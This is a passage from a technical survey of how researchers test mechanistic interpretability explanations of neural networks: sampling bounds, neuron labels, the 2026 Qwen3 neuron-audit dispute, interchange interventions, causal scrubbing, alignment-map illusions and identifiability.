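The calculation also assumes that the researcher fixed the explanation before drawing the test inputs. Circuits usually come out of a search, and if the search used the same inputs, the winner may match them partly by luck. Suppose there were $M$ candidates. The chance that at least one candidate with a disagreement rate of $q$ or more passes all $n$ tests is at most $Me^{-qn}$. Setting this to 5% gives a new bound on the disagreement rate of the chosen candidate:

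$$q<\frac{\ln M+3}{n}.$$

For circuits, $M$ is enormous. One common graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between components. If a circuit can be any 300 of those edges, $\ln M$ is about 1,696, so with 10,000 tests the bound is roughly 17%, compared with 0.03% for an explanation fixed beforehand.

The 17% is an upper bound on how often such a circuit fails, not an estimate. It allows for a search that tried every possible set of 300 edges and picked one that matched the network on the sampled inputs by luck. Real search methods examine far fewer sets, but a researcher who wants to claim a lower rate from the same data has to justify it using the details of the search.

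The disagreement rate is much easier to bound with held-out data. If the researcher uses 5,000 inputs to find the circuit and the other 5,000 only to test it, a perfect score on the second set bounds the rate at 0.06%, however many candidates the search considered. The bound no longer holds if someone adjusts the circuit in response to the held-out result and then tests it on the same inputs again.

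Held-out inputs come from the same distribution as the rest. If no input is more than, say, ten times as likely under another distribution as in the test, the disagreement rate there can be at most ten times as high. The bound doesn't cover inputs that the test distribution never produces. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates never repeat both names, so testing more sentences built from them could not have revealed that the S-inhibition heads behave unexpectedly on passages that repeat both names. Even within the range that a test covers, a circuit can match the network at every sampled point and fail between them.

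### Agreement on every possible input

For a small enough task, researchers can check every input instead of sampling. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only $113^2=12{,}769$ possible inputs, which a computer can check in moments. If the network and an explanation of it both give the right answer on every input, their disagreement rate is exactly zero, but this still doesn't show how the network does the addition.

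Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two different algorithms in networks trained on modular addition. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ for a modulus $p$ and some whole number $k$. The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying the coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb ,$$

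with a similar formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. If the circle is drawn in the complex plane, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac12\left(e^{\mathrm{i}wa}+e^{\mathrm{i}wb}\right)=\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)e^{\mathrm{i}w(a+b)/2}.$$

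The midpoint's direction from the centre depends only on the sum $a+b$, up to a reversal, so the network can compute the answer from the line through the centre and the midpoint. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference $a-b$. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal nearly vanishes. With $p=113$ and $k=1$, two numbers that are 56 apart leave only 1.4% of the full signal. A network that uses this method needs several circles with different values of $k$, so that at least one gives a strong signal for any pair of numbers.

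Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data could learn different algorithms after small changes to their settings or starting weights. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. A researcher who had worked out the clock algorithm in one network could therefore use it to explain another, find that its outputs matched the network's on all 12,769 inputs, and still be wrong about the mechanism.

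Comparing the scores instead of the answers would expose this mistake, because the pizza algorithm's scores depend on $a-b$ and the clock algorithm's don't. It wouldn't help in the example of adding 1 and 2 in the wrong order, where the two procedures compute the same function. It is also debatable how different the clock and pizza algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as variants of a single, more abstract algorithm, and at that level of detail the researcher in the clock and pizza example would have been right.

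### Tests designed to find failures

Several papers from 2024 kept the basic method of comparing outputs but made the comparison harder to pass.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests of the usual claims about circuits, namely that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and that every part of the circuit is needed. One test compares the circuit with randomly chosen circuits, which provides a baseline for its faithfulness score. Of the six circuits examined, those that programmers had built into a model by hand behaved as the theory predicts, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria only to varying degrees.

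Averages and random samples both give little weight to an explanation's worst cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for those cases in three published circuits, including Wang and colleagues'. They measured how far each circuit's output probabilities diverged from the full model's on each input, then studied the inputs with the largest divergence. Wang and colleagues' circuit, and another for completing the documentation of a Python function, failed to match the model on some ordinary inputs from the tasks they were supposed to explain. A single example like this can refute an explanation, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret because it may have missed inputs where the explanation fails.

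Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models still match the originals outside the original distribution. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping them into clusters. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on new kinds of input, such as deeper nesting. Sometimes the simplified model failed on new inputs that the original handled. In other cases it did better than the original, which is equally a failure if the purpose is to describe the original.

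A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove, or ablate, the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that scores for published circuits change a great deal with apparently minor details of the ablation. Wang and colleagues' template averages, for example, preserve the grammar, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. If they had set the activations to zero, the circuit would have had to determine the grammar as well. The 87% therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, and testing more sentences would not change that.

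A last kind of control checks whether an interpretability method also produces convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which popular methods, including some that intervene on activations, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparently meaningful brain activity in a dead salmon. If a method scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, the score is not evidence that the explanation describes anything learned. The explanation may still be accurate, because a random network also computes something. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against.

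### Guarantees for neuron labels

Many explanations are much simpler than a circuit. They label a single neuron with a concept, such as "cat" or "lung opacity", and researchers judge the label by whether the neuron is active on inputs that fit it. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) proved sampling bounds for this case. They observed that labelling a neuron is roughly the reverse of training, since it means searching for a human concept that matches part of a network instead of a network that matches human labels. The mathematics of learning from samples therefore applies to both.

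Their setting has a fixed list of $M$ candidate labels and a probing dataset of $n$ independently drawn images. For each label they compute a similarity score between the label and the neuron, and they choose the label with the highest score. If the score is accuracy, the fraction of images on which the neuron is on exactly when the label applies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every label's measured score is within

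$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single label fixed in advance. The penalty for choosing is small here because the logarithm of 1,000 is only about 7. The chosen label's true score is at most twice the margin, or 4.6 points, below that of the best label on the list. The margin shrinks with the square root of $n$, more slowly than the $3/n$ above, because it has to cover labels that match imperfectly.

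The theorem requires a finite list, and even the labels that a language model writes freely are finite in number. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ labels of 20 words each. For the same 10,000 images, the formula then gives a margin of just under 10 points, as long as the rule for deciding when a label applies stays fixed.

A tight margin is of little use if the score is uninformative. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a neuron is active on 5% of inputs and a concept is present in only 0.1%. The concept accounts for fewer than 2% of the neuron's activations, so it would be a very poor label, but its accuracy is 95.1% because the neuron is off and the concept absent on almost all inputs. A label that never applied to any input would score 95.0%. Accuracy also had the smallest sampling error of the five scores in the simulation, so it is the easiest to guarantee even though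 it would be the most misleading.

Other scores have the opposite problem. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it. For a concept this rare, a sample of 10,000 contains only about ten positive images. With 1,000 candidate labels, the margin for AUROC is then about 73 percentage points, which is too wide to guarantee much. Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It gives the bad label 1.8%. Yan and colleagues suggest choosing the score according to how common the concept is and collecting more data if needed.

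They also ask whether a second dataset would produce the same label. That depends on how far the best label's true score exceeds those of the other labels. If the lead is $\Delta$, their argument implies that choosing by accuracy gives the wrong label with probability at most $2Me^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. For 1,000 labels and 10,000 images, this bound is below 1% when the lead is five percentage points. When the lead is two points, the bound is far above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Near-synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle" could easily have scores that close.

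To measure stability, Yan and colleagues resample the probing dataset with replacement, rerun the labelling method each time, and collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until they account for 95 of 100 runs. They tried this with two labelling methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Network Dissection, which uses images annotated by people, gave more stable and more concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text, gave more varied labels, including abstractions such as "fostering".

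The proof gives a lower bound on the probability that the resulting set contains the right label, but it wrongly treats the 100 runs as independent samples from the whole population of images. All the runs reuse one probing dataset, so if that dataset is unrepresentative, they will tend to be wrong together. The bound also assumes that the right label is on the list and leads the other labels by a known amount.

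Yan and colleagues' own motivating example shows an error that the statistics can miss. They imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that really responds to markings used by one hospital. If the markings and the disease nearly always occur together in the data, the wrong label will have a high score, a small margin and perfect stability. The guarantee will be correct, because the label does match the neuron on that distribution, but it will fail at a hospital that doesn't use those markings.

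### The dispute over Qwen3-32B

People began arguing publicly about neuron labels in October 2026, when Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in large language models. The common view had been that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which researchers call polysemanticity. Cammarata reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its neurons can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and each end of that range is a pole. By his estimate, roughly nine poles in ten respond mainly to one thing, though many also respond to a few minor variations on it. About 7% combine two connected roles, and the last 2–4% are still unexplained.

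An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. As the blogger thezvi points out, the two figures aren't directly comparable. The older project studied GPT-2 XL and counted a neuron if a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half the variance in its activations. The new audit counts a neuron if someone can recognise its main job. Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% is far too large to be chance. But a bigger sample couldn't show how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from a more generous criterion.

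Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's criterion for a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

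Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one views as "one thing", and he advises against relying on a single score. He thinks it matters more why things share a neuron, and he suggests it happens because neurons start detecting related things as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, and on a loose definition the neuron still detects one thing. But nobody given only the label "iy" would predict that it fires on "do it yourself", so an explanation precise enough to test would have to be longer.

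Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had long presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the front of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. These observations favour the new label, because "cat or car" predicts none of them. A revision of the essay at the end of October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

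An analyst who finds a label by trying descriptions until one fits all the examples has in effect searched a long list, so the fit to those examples is weak evidence for the label. The analyst needs to test the label on new inputs that played no part in suggesting it.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published tests of that sort on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to a judge model. Using only the description, the judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with vague labels.

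The 95% accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so about 98% of its positive predictions would be false. Comparing against random text also makes the test easier, and it might not distinguish a neuron for Colorado from one for the western United States.

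Tigges and colleagues obtained their clearest results for strong activations. They found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in each run increased the model's loss, its average error at predicting text, by only 2.9%. When they switched a neuron off and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, the replacement repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Sampling is most likely to miss rare modes. By the $3/n$ rule, to have a 95% chance of seeing a mode that makes up one in 1,000 of a neuron's firings, someone has to inspect about 3,000 firings.

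All these figures describe the texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this matters more than usual because people want interpretability chiefly to predict novel behaviour. testingthewaters asks for the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and also proposes, as a baseline, that any explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by simply reading the prompt.

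Hindustan Times also reports Nanda's further worry that a neuron that recognises pointed objects might play a part in a harmful plan when it fires together with one that represents socks. Even a correct label for every neuron would describe only the variables of an explanation, not the steps that turn one layer's variables into the next. Errors in those steps are the ones that can build up.

The meaning of a label also changes when researchers look at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the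 neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", a word that the automated description of its activations doesn't mention.

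## Testing an explanation by changing internal activations

When two procedures compute the same function, researchers can often tell them apart by changing an activation partway through the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This tests the steps as well as the end result, because the later steps have to respond correctly to a value that the input would not have produced.

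### A network that adds three digits

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with an imagined network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at a location $L_1$, stores $z$ at another location $L_2$, and then adds the two. An interchange intervention tests the claim about $L_1$ as follows:

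1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. Run the explanation on the base input, but give its first sum the value from the source input, $4+5=9$. The explanation then predicts $9+3=12$.
3. Run the network on the source input and save the activations at $L_1$.
4. Run the network on the base input, replace its activations at $L_1$ with the saved ones, and let the later steps run as usual.
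5. Check whether the network's output is 12.

Now suppose the network really stores $x$ at $L_1$ and $y+z$ at $L_2$. It still adds correctly, so its ordinary outputs match the explanation's on all 1,000 possible inputs. But the swap puts 4 at $L_1$ and leaves $2+3$ at $L_2$, so the network outputs 9 instead of 12.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps for which the network and the explanation give the same output. The 1,000 inputs form a million ordered pairs of base and source. In this second network, the outputs agree only when the base and source have the same middle digit, so the IIA at $L_1$ is 10%.

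*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a less extreme case, in which a network takes two truth values and answers correctly on all four possible inputs. The proposed explanation has two internal variables. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, or 32 swaps across the two variables, and the network's output differs from the explanation's prediction on six of them, so the IIA is 81.25%. Further training on the swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers. The explanation therefore fits the retrained network better than the original, even though both give the same answers on all four inputs.

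Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the method to real models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a language model, was right on 88% of a difficult test set, and a simpler network was right on 46%. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed the researchers' proposed tree of logical steps, whereas the simpler network did not. A probe, a classifier trained to read a variable from activations, could not have established this because it can find information that the network stores but never uses.

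### Exact and approximate abstraction

Causal abstraction is the general definition behind these tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network $N$ and the explanation $A$ as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and an intervention overrides some of the rules, usually by fixing a variable's value. Let $\tau$ translate the network's values into the explanation's, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the explanation. The abstraction is exact if

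$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i))=\mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the explanation. In a constructive abstraction, each of the explanation's variables also has its own group of neurons, and no two groups overlap.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses IIA to measure approximate abstraction, on the grounds that exact abstraction is too much to expect of a network that learned a complex task. An IIA of 95% means that the explanation correctly predicts the result of 95% of swaps on average.

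IIA is an average, so it doesn't show where an explanation fails. Suppose an explanation holds for 80% of inputs and a swap works only if both inputs belong to that group. The IIA is then 64%. An explanation that was slightly wrong everywhere could score the same, though it would be much less useful. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes looking for sets of inputs on which the explanation holds fully, which would distinguish these two cases.

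Constructive abstraction also assumes that whole neurons store the variables, and often they don't. Two neurons might store one variable in their sum and another in their difference, so that swapping either neuron would disturb both variables. *Finding Alignments* deals with this through distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and rotates back. To swap along a single direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces the base activations $h_b$ with

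$$h_b+\big(v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v ,$$

where $h_s$ is the source activations. Gradient descent, the method used to train networks, adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after a swap match the explanation's predictions as closely as possible.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a case where this approach succeeded. The network decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, a pair of identical shapes matches a pair of identical faces. Researchers suspected that the network judged each pair separately and then compared the results. They couldn't match this algorithm to groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the network's activations.

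### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, a variable is changed and the hypothesis predicts a new output. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It instead replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. An activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can be replaced with its value on any other input. If the hypothesis matches the activation to a variable, the replacement must come from an input that gives the variable the same value.

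For example, on the input (1, 2, 3), the activations at $L_1$ may come from (0, 3, 7), because $0+3$ equals $1+2$. Those at $L_2$ may come from (8, 8, 3), because its third number is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. A network that keeps $x$ at $L_1$ and $y+z$ at $L_2$ would output $0+11=11$. In a longer explanation, the procedure works backwards from the output and applies the same rule at every step, so one run can combine activations from many inputs.

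The score is usually the fraction of the loss that the scrubbed network recovers:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{random}}-\ell_{\text{scrubbed}}}{\ell_{\text{random}}-\ell_{\text{network}}} .$$

Here $\ell_{\text{network}}$ is the original network's loss, and $\ell_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when researchers compare its outputs with the right answers for other, randomly chosen inputs. If the original loss is 1.0, the random loss 3.0 and the scrubbed loss 1.4, the hypothesis recovers 80%, meaning that 80% of the network's advantage over random matching survives the replacements. This doesn't show that the hypothesis explains 80% of the mechanism. Because the loss is an average, errors can cancel, as they can in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score.

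Causal scrubbing is poor at rejecting hypotheses that are too detailed. Suppose someone claims that $L_1$ stores the first two digits separately, when it really stores only their sum. On the input (1, 2, 3), the claim allows replacements only from inputs that begin with 1 and 2. These replacements preserve the sum, so the false claim passes the test. At the extreme, a hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single step allows no replacement that could change the output, so it recovers 100% of the loss.

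Interchange interventions at $L_1$ don't reject the false claim either, because the true and false claims predict the same outputs. Palumbo and colleagues criticise both methods because they tend to compare outputs without checking that the internal values match. That check would expose the mistake here, since no alignment map can recover a 1 and a 2 from a location that stores only a 3.

### Which swaps researchers test

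A computer could try all one million pairs of three-digit inputs. Language models have far too many inputs for that, so researchers test a sample of swaps. A proof can sometimes cover every patched value in a range. Without such a proof, the sampling bounds for ordinary outputs also apply to swaps, as long as the swaps are independent.

Activation swaps are not independent if they reuse the same inputs. For example, 100 inputs give 9,900 ordered pairs to swap between. If the explanation fails on 1% of all inputs, there is a 37% chance that the sample of 100 contains none of the failing inputs, and all 9,900 swaps may then succeed. Drawing two new inputs for each swap avoids this problem.

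Even a large independent sample supports claims only about the kind of input it was drawn from. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intervention that makes a model refuse requests. A successful test shows that changing the activation changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

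A swap can also create a state that no input would produce. This doesn't happen in the digit network, because the input (4, 5, 3) puts 9 at $L_1$ and 3 at $L_2$. But if a language model stores a name in two places and a swap changes only one of them, later layers receive contradictory information that no sentence would produce. Their response may reveal little about what they normally do.

One reply is to allow only values that the network produces, a restriction that *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) considers natural for neural networks. Interchange interventions satisfy this restriction at each location, while setting activations to zero often doesn't. However, the restriction still allows unnatural combinations of values. Grant and colleagues also reply that some unnatural states are harmless because they differ from normal ones only in directions that later layers ignore,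 while others are pernicious because they activate pathways that are normally inactive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses this distinction and points out that a misleading intervention may also produce a state that the network reaches on other inputs. Checking that a patched state looks normal is therefore useful but not sufficient.

### Backup components

Interventions can make a correct explanation look wrong if other parts of the network compensate. The backup heads did this in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so someone who ablated only the name mover heads might have concluded that those heads hardly mattered. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues that found the same problem when researchers patch whole components of large language models.

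If the output doesn't change when researchers intervene on a component, that is by itself only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component, because backup components may compensate. Researchers can check for this by intervening on the component and its suspected backups together, though they first have to find the backups. They can also hold later components at the values they had before the intervention, so that those components can't compensate. This measures the component's direct effect on the output, but it also blocks any normal effect that passes through the components held fixed.

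### Effects through an inactive path

Makelov and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite mistake, in which patching a direction changes the output as predicted even though the network doesn't use that direction. This can happen in a network with two neurons. The first neuron is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second neuron determines the output but is 0 on both inputs. The table shows the effect of copying different parts of the activations from A into a run on B.

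| Part copied from A | Resulting activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

Copying all the activations has no effect because the network doesn't use the difference between A and B. Copying only the diagonal direction does change the output. The first neuron's activation differs between the inputs, and copying along the diagonal transfers that difference to the second neuron, which can affect the output but is normally inactive. DAS looks for directions that have the predicted effect, so it can easily find this one.

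Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the model that Wang and colleagues had studied. It seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. The illusion is likely to occur in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each one turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream that they believe does encode the positions, based on its effect on the output and on further experiments that traced its role in the circuit.

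Wu and colleagues disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). As *Parasite Features* summarises their case, a direction the network really uses may lie partly in the space that later layers ignore, so this overlap doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. A small change to the example supports their argument. If both neurons are 1 on input A and −1 on input B, the diagonal direction does carry the variable, even though later layers ignore the first neuron. Copying the diagonal then has the same effect as copying both neurons.

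That comparison is a useful check in general. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole state. In the table, 1 and −1 add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state. In one example, a small language model judged whether a film review should end in "terrible" or "great". Copying a single DAS direction just before the output shifted the log-odds three times as far as copying the entire state. DAS usually trains on an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of switching the whole input, most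 of the excess disappeared across 14 models. They conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not by itself stronger evidence. IIA can hide the excess because it measures only which answer wins, not by how much.

*Parasite Features* shows that a direction can be misleading even when no ignored neuron is involved. One test used a rule that English doesn't have, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A competent model stores the subject's gender and has a direction that controls whether the verb is plural, but predicting English doesn't require connecting the two. A trained alignment map connected them anyway, so that swapping gender changed the verb. The paper also proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output.

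Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so with an internal variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in $27+64$ with the carry from $18+11$, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation alone couldn't match this variable to the model, but a rotation followed by an adjustable linear map on just two coordinates could.

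When the researchers then removed those two dimensions from the model, its accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The model seems hardly to depend on the directions that gave such good control over its answers, although the researchers acknowledge that backup components could also explain the small drop. As further evidence, they found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In a control using subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions lined up.

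### An alignment map that fits any algorithm

These misleading directions came from linear maps or ones close to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
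- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The main idea comes from the second and third assumptions. Because every input produces distinct activations, a complex enough map can recover the input from them and compute any variable the algorithm might use. After a swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts, so the map itself performs the algorithm's computation.

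The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and a version of Wang and colleagues' task. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, the IIA reached 100% even on randomly initialised models. They could also match the algorithm to models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

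Training sometimes failed. In the task with two pairs of objects, one candidate algorithm copied the first object before computing the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map, which the researchers attribute to the map having too little capacity. In the language-model experiment, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data. The map had learned to handle particular names rather than to read the order of names in general.

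One remedy is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions or rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The linear result looks much more like a measurement of the network, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A linear map would also miss any variables that a network stores nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* shows that a linear map can still connect unrelated directions.

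Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but reply that it concerns a minimal sense of implementing an algorithm. They argue that an explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. If a model compares prices by a general method, for example, the explanation should work for Turkish lira as well as Canadian dollars. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variations. By this standard, the map that failed on new names is a poor explanation despite its perfect score on familiar ones. This is the most practical reply to the theorem, but the result depends on which new inputs the researchers choose, and several algorithms might still pass the same test.

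### The condition that a passed test supports

In the convergence argument, passing an intervention test is evidence of consistency, the condition that each step of the explanation makes only a small local error. If swaps at one variable and at the next both have the predicted effects, the step between them is probably right, at least in the respects that matter for the output. The evidence is stronger if the researchers restricted the alignment map in advance and tested it on new inputs.

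IIA is still indirect evidence because it doesn't measure local error. Suppose again that a network adds 1 and then 2, while the explanation adds 2 and then 1. Replacing the intermediate value with the one from a source input makes both output the source input's answer, so the IIA is 100%. But if the alignment map is the identity, each step has a local error of 1. Both errors are zero if the map instead adds 1 to the network's intermediate value, but we can't tell from the swaps which map is right.

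Interchange interventions provide less evidence about stability, meaning how later steps handle a slightly wrong value, because they replace one correct value with another. To test stability, researchers have to introduce small errors and follow them through the layers, much as Ameisen and colleagues did with their replacement model.

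## Whether there is only one mechanism to find

In the tests so far, researchers compare one explanation with the network without checking whether a different one would do just as well. Explanations can't converge to a single mechanism if the evidence fits several. Hadamard similarly required problems in differential equations to have a unique solution. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited evidence of a given kind would determine its value. Likewise, an explanation is identifiable under a test if only one explanation, or one class of equivalent explanations, can pass.

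### What a search for the best explanation converges to

Suppose a researcher scores every candidate explanation $e$ on $n$ sampled inputs and keeps the winner, $\hat e_n$. Let $Q_n(e)$ be the score on the sample and $Q(e)$ the score over the whole distribution of inputs. By a standard theorem in statistics, the winner approaches a target $e^*$ as $n$ grows if two conditions hold:

1. The measured scores become accurate for all candidates at once, so the largest error, $\sup_e|Q_n(e)-Q(e)|$, goes to zero.
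2. The target is well separated. For every distance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a gap $\eta>0$ such that any explanation at least $\varepsilon$ away from $e^*$ has a true score of at most $Q(e^*)-\eta$.

To prove this, suppose every measured score is within $\eta/2$ of the true one. Then any explanation at least $\varepsilon$ from the target $e^*$ has a measured score below $Q(e^*)-\eta/2$, while the target's measured score is above it. The explanation with the highest measured score must therefore be less than $\varepsilon$ from the target.

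The sampling bounds for neuron labels establish the first condition. Yan and colleagues needed the best label to have a clear lead over the others because of the second. If only two candidates remain and their accuracies differ by 0.1 percentage points, their bound requires nearly nine million inputs to pick the better one with 95% confidence.

When two explanations agree with the network exactly as often as each other, no number of test inputs is enough to choose between them. If each disagrees with the network on 10% of inputs, but not the same 10%, then even after a million tests, chance determines which one scores higher. If both match the network on every input, they tie on every sample, and the choice depends on which one the search tried first.

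Part of the theorem still holds when explanations tie for the highest score. If every explanation outside the tied group scores clearly worse, the winner approaches the group, though it may switch between members forever. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the target is a good explanation, because the target is only the highest scorer on the list, and everything on the list may be mediocre or worse.

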